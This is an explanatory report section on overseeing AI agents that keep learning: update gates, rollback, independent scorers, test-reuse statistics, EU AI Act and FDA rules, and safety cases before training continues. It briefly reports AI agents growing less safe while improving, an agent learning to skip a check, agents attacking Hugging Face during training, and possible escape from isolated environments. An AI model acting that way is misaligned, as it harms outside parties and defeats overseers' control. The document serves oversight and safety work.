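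## How can people check the changes that learning makes?

People can check a learning agent by treating each change as a new version that has to pass tests before it replaces the old one. An earlier approval isn't enough, because learning may have changed the behaviour that people approved.

### Why one approval isn't enough

Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent in January and approves it. By March, the developer has updated the controller's weights twice, the agent has stored thousands of notes and written three tools, and the operator has added an expert model. The January test did not cover the system as it is now. Good performance since then doesn't show that the system is still safe, because the agents that Shao and colleagues studied became less safe while getting better at their work.

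The system can also change without any training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with four connected AI systems. One rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The supplier then updates the rating system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But a "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

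A controller can have the same problem with an expert model. Suppose the controller accepts an answer unchecked when the expert reports at least 80% confidence, and sends the rest to a person who corrects any errors.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Before the expert's update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the expert | 845 | 887 |
| Answers with at least 80% confidence | 700 | 900 |
| Wrong answers among those | 35 | 63 |

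The expert has improved, but it has also become more confident, and the number of wrong answers that reach users has almost doubled. Testing the expert alone would miss this, so an operator has to test the whole system after a supplier's update. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, the operator can send each expert the same set of questions every day and look for changes in its answers, confidence or refusals.

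### An update gate

An update gate is a procedure that every new version has to pass before it reaches all users.

1. *Freeze the candidate.* The developer saves the weights, memory, prompts and tools, records the version of every expert, and turns off learning. Otherwise the agent could change during the tests or store their answers.
2. *Rerun fixed tests of ability and safety.* These should include ordinary tasks, harmful requests, hidden instructions and tools that return false values. They also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch unnecessary refusals.
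3. *Compare the results with the last version's.* The developer sets the acceptable limits before seeing any results, and doesn't let a gain in ability make up for a loss of safety.
4. *Release to a few users.* Most people keep the old version while the operator watches complaints, alarms and unusual actions in the new one.
5. *Keep the means to roll back.* The operator keeps the old version ready to run and practises returning to it.

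Comparing each candidate only with the last version can miss a slow decline. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, and that rate falls by half a percentage point with each update. On 300 test requests, that is one or two fewer refusals, which looks like noise. After 30 updates, the agent refuses only 80%. The developer should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

A small release limits the damage from common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and 1% of them go to the new version, a fault that affects one task in 100 will appear about ten times on the first day. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day.

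Undoing a learned change takes more than reloading old weights. If the operator restores the weights but keeps the memory, the old controller will read notes that the new one wrote. If a system has trained its memories into its weights, as *ENGRAM* does, deleting the notes won't remove what it learned from them. An outside supplier may also have withdrawn the old version of an expert. Rolling back also can't recover a payment or an email, so the limits on irreversible actions still matter.

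### Who controls the scorer, and how often a test can be used

Anyone who gains from a higher score has a reason to weaken the scorer, or at least not to look hard for its faults. The developers of an update may need it to pass to meet a launch date, so a different team should choose the safety tests and decide whether the update passes. A company that sells an expert model shouldn't write the test that determines how often the controller calls that model.

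The controller should have no access to the scorer's code or the hidden answers. If the developer changes the scorer and the agent together, the scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so the developer also has to score the old agent with the new scorer.

Even accurate scoring becomes misleading when a developer keeps using the same test to choose between candidates. Suppose a developer makes 20 candidates that would each complete 80% of real tasks, and tries them all on the same 300 test tasks. The best will score about 84% on average, although it is no better than the others and just happens to suit those 300 tasks. If the developer builds the next 20 candidates from the winner and reuses the test, they will again select for whatever suits those tasks. Over enough rounds, this selection fits the candidates to the test, even if none of them ever trained on its answers.

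Developers can slow overfitting to tests by using one set for everyday work and keeping another hidden for release decisions. The team that holds the hidden set should report only a pass or a failure whenever it can, because detailed scores make it easier for developers to tune the system to the test. The team also has to replace tasks over time. It should keep some unchanged so that people can compare versions months apart, but a rising score on those tasks alone is weak evidence of improvement.

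### What 300 clean tests show

A candidate that passes every safety test may still be unsafe. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, *n* tests without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. For 300 tests, that limit is about 1%, and lower rates remain possible. The last column shows what the limit would mean for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

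| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

This works only if the tests resemble the agent's real tasks and differ from each other. Three hundred rewordings of one refund request are closer to one test than to three hundred. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who look for cases where the agent fails.

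When an agent updates daily, yesterday's clean tests are only indirect evidence about today's version. Running 300 new tests each day never gets the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. Suppose the developer rejects any version that fails even one test. A version that fails in 0.5% of cases still has a 22% chance of passing. If the developer tests one such version every day for a week, the chance that at least one passes is 83%. The same rule would reject a much safer version, with a failure rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of the time.

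More tests help with both problems. Software could run 3,000 a day for about $280, at the 9.2 cents per task that Orchestrator-8B averaged. But a person who spent five minutes on each record would need 250 hours to read one day's results. A daily gate therefore depends almost entirely on automatic scorers and has the same faults they do.

### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that learn after release cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

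Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice among the Annex III areas. A controller that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that writes code or handles ordinary refunds usually wouldn't.

A controller that ranks applicants and learns from managers' ratings of its shortlists can create a feedback loop. If managers favour graduates of one university, the controller shortlists more of them, receives more ratings about them, and learns the preference more strongly. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market under their name) to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any loops that remain.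 Providers must also make the system perform consistently throughout its life and state its accuracy in the instructions.

The rule on feedback loops covers only part of what can go wrong. An agent that learns to skip a resource-intensive check may not produce biased outputs, although the duty to perform consistently could still apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which a model receives data that differs from its training data. An agent's earlier outputs can change the cases it later receives, which can make an old test less relevant even if the agent stays the same.

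Article 14, reproduced in *CHAPTER III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers human oversight while a system is in use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require them to approve each update. But their understanding of an agent's limits may become outdated as the agent learns, so an operator should tell them what each update changed.

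The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*, even if the same organisation goes on using the system, under the European Commission's *Article 43*. According to CERRE, a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

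Under the same article, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, which seems broad enough to include changes to memory as well as weights.

CERRE's examples show how hard it is to decide whether a change counts as a substantial modification. If a company extends a hiring system from applicants to promotions and adds staff records and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the past year's applications counts, though this could change its relative accuracy across demographic groups. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, whether the change is substantial depends partly on whether the first assessment covered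 that possibility. In the hospital example, perhaps no single system has been substantially modified, although the overall risk has changed.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A narrow plan leads to frequent reassessment, while a very broad one could allow nearly any update. Outside assessors won't always prevent an overly broad plan, because the Act currently provides for outside assessment of only the biometric systems in Annex III. A useful plan would state what may change, which tests the new version must pass, and which results would stop its release.

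The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the suppliers of its models and tools on the information and technical access it needs. That agreement could sensibly require suppliers to give notice before they change an expert model. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

Several other limits narrow the rules' reach.

- A system that only prepares material for someone else's decision may not count as high-risk, depending on its provider's assessment.
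- In the 2026 amendments, the European Union specified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption for older systems is hard to apply to agents that learn. A controller's weights could change every day while its architecture, reward and update procedure stay the same, and the amendments leave unclear whether this counts as a change in design. A general-purpose agent might also begin to compare job candidates even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE says the Act's current rule suits such cases poorly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*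 (2026) are meant to help companies classify their systems, but the May version was a draft for comment.

### Planned changes to medical software in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more concrete procedure for planned changes, but only for medical devices. Its guidance on devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

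Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, require a minimum accuracy for each type of scanner, and assess the risk of missing small tumours. Changing the software to detect a different disease would be outside the plan. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when they need a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

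The FDA and the EU both let a company plan changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas for many high-risk uses in the EU, the provider would judge its own plan. The FDA's method is slower to set up, and it suits changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand. If a controller writes its own memories, its developer can't list them in advance, but could still specify where they may come from, which actions they may influence and which tests the agent must pass after storing them.

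### Safety cases before training continues

A check before release comes too late if a model does harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems.

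In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For training, the argument would have to show that the next stage of the run is acceptably safe, even if the developer never releases the model.

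For example, a developer might claim that a model won't be able to leave its isolated environment during the next two weeks of training. The evidence could include testers' attempts to break out, the latest measurements of the model's hacking skill and a forecast of how fast that skill will grow. If the model improved faster than forecast, the argument would no longer hold and the developer would have to pause training. A list of passed tests wouldn't show when to pause, because it only describes the model before the next stage begins.

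Existing policies partly overlap with this approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan to evaluate models during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed outside the company and, in some cases, inside it. A safety case before each stage would also require someone to justify going ahead.

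Its value would depend on who can reject it. A developer that has put an expensive run on hold benefits from a favourable conclusion, just as it benefits from a high test score. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, arguing that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. Giving an outside reviewer the power to stop a run would fit that reasoning. Forecasting would remain the hardest part, because a model may develop abilities that nobody thought to measure.

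### Continuous learning or frozen releases

The case for continuous learning is that a frozen agent repeats known mistakes until its next release, while a system like Cursor's Composer can correct them within hours. Small, frequent updates can also make it easier to find the change that caused a fault. Freezing the controller also doesn't keep the whole system fixed, because customers, tools and other companies' models keep changing.

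The main reason to freeze releases is to gather more evidence about each version. If a version stays the same for 30 days and passes 300 new tests each day, the highest plausible failure rate falls from 1% after the first day to about 0.03% after 9,000 tests. Investigators can also reproduce its mistakes, and overseers have time to learn its limits. Poisoned feedback can't affect users until a new version has passed the gate.

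Harm may also take time to appear. If unjustified refunds show up only in the monthly accounts, an agent that updates daily could go through 30 versions, each built on the last, before anyone notices. The operator would then have to work out which earlier version to restore. The agent should therefore update no faster than people can discover the harms that matter most, unless the operator can easily reverse its actions.

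Many operators could collect feedback every day but release a new controller once a month. Urgent restrictions, such as removing a permission or blocking a compromised tool, shouldn't wait for the full release checks, but the operator should test the system afterwards because the controller may send the work to a worse model or tool. Operators can treat memory the same way. They can save a customer's new address to a database immediately but hold a general lesson, such as "refunds make customers happy", until the next release.
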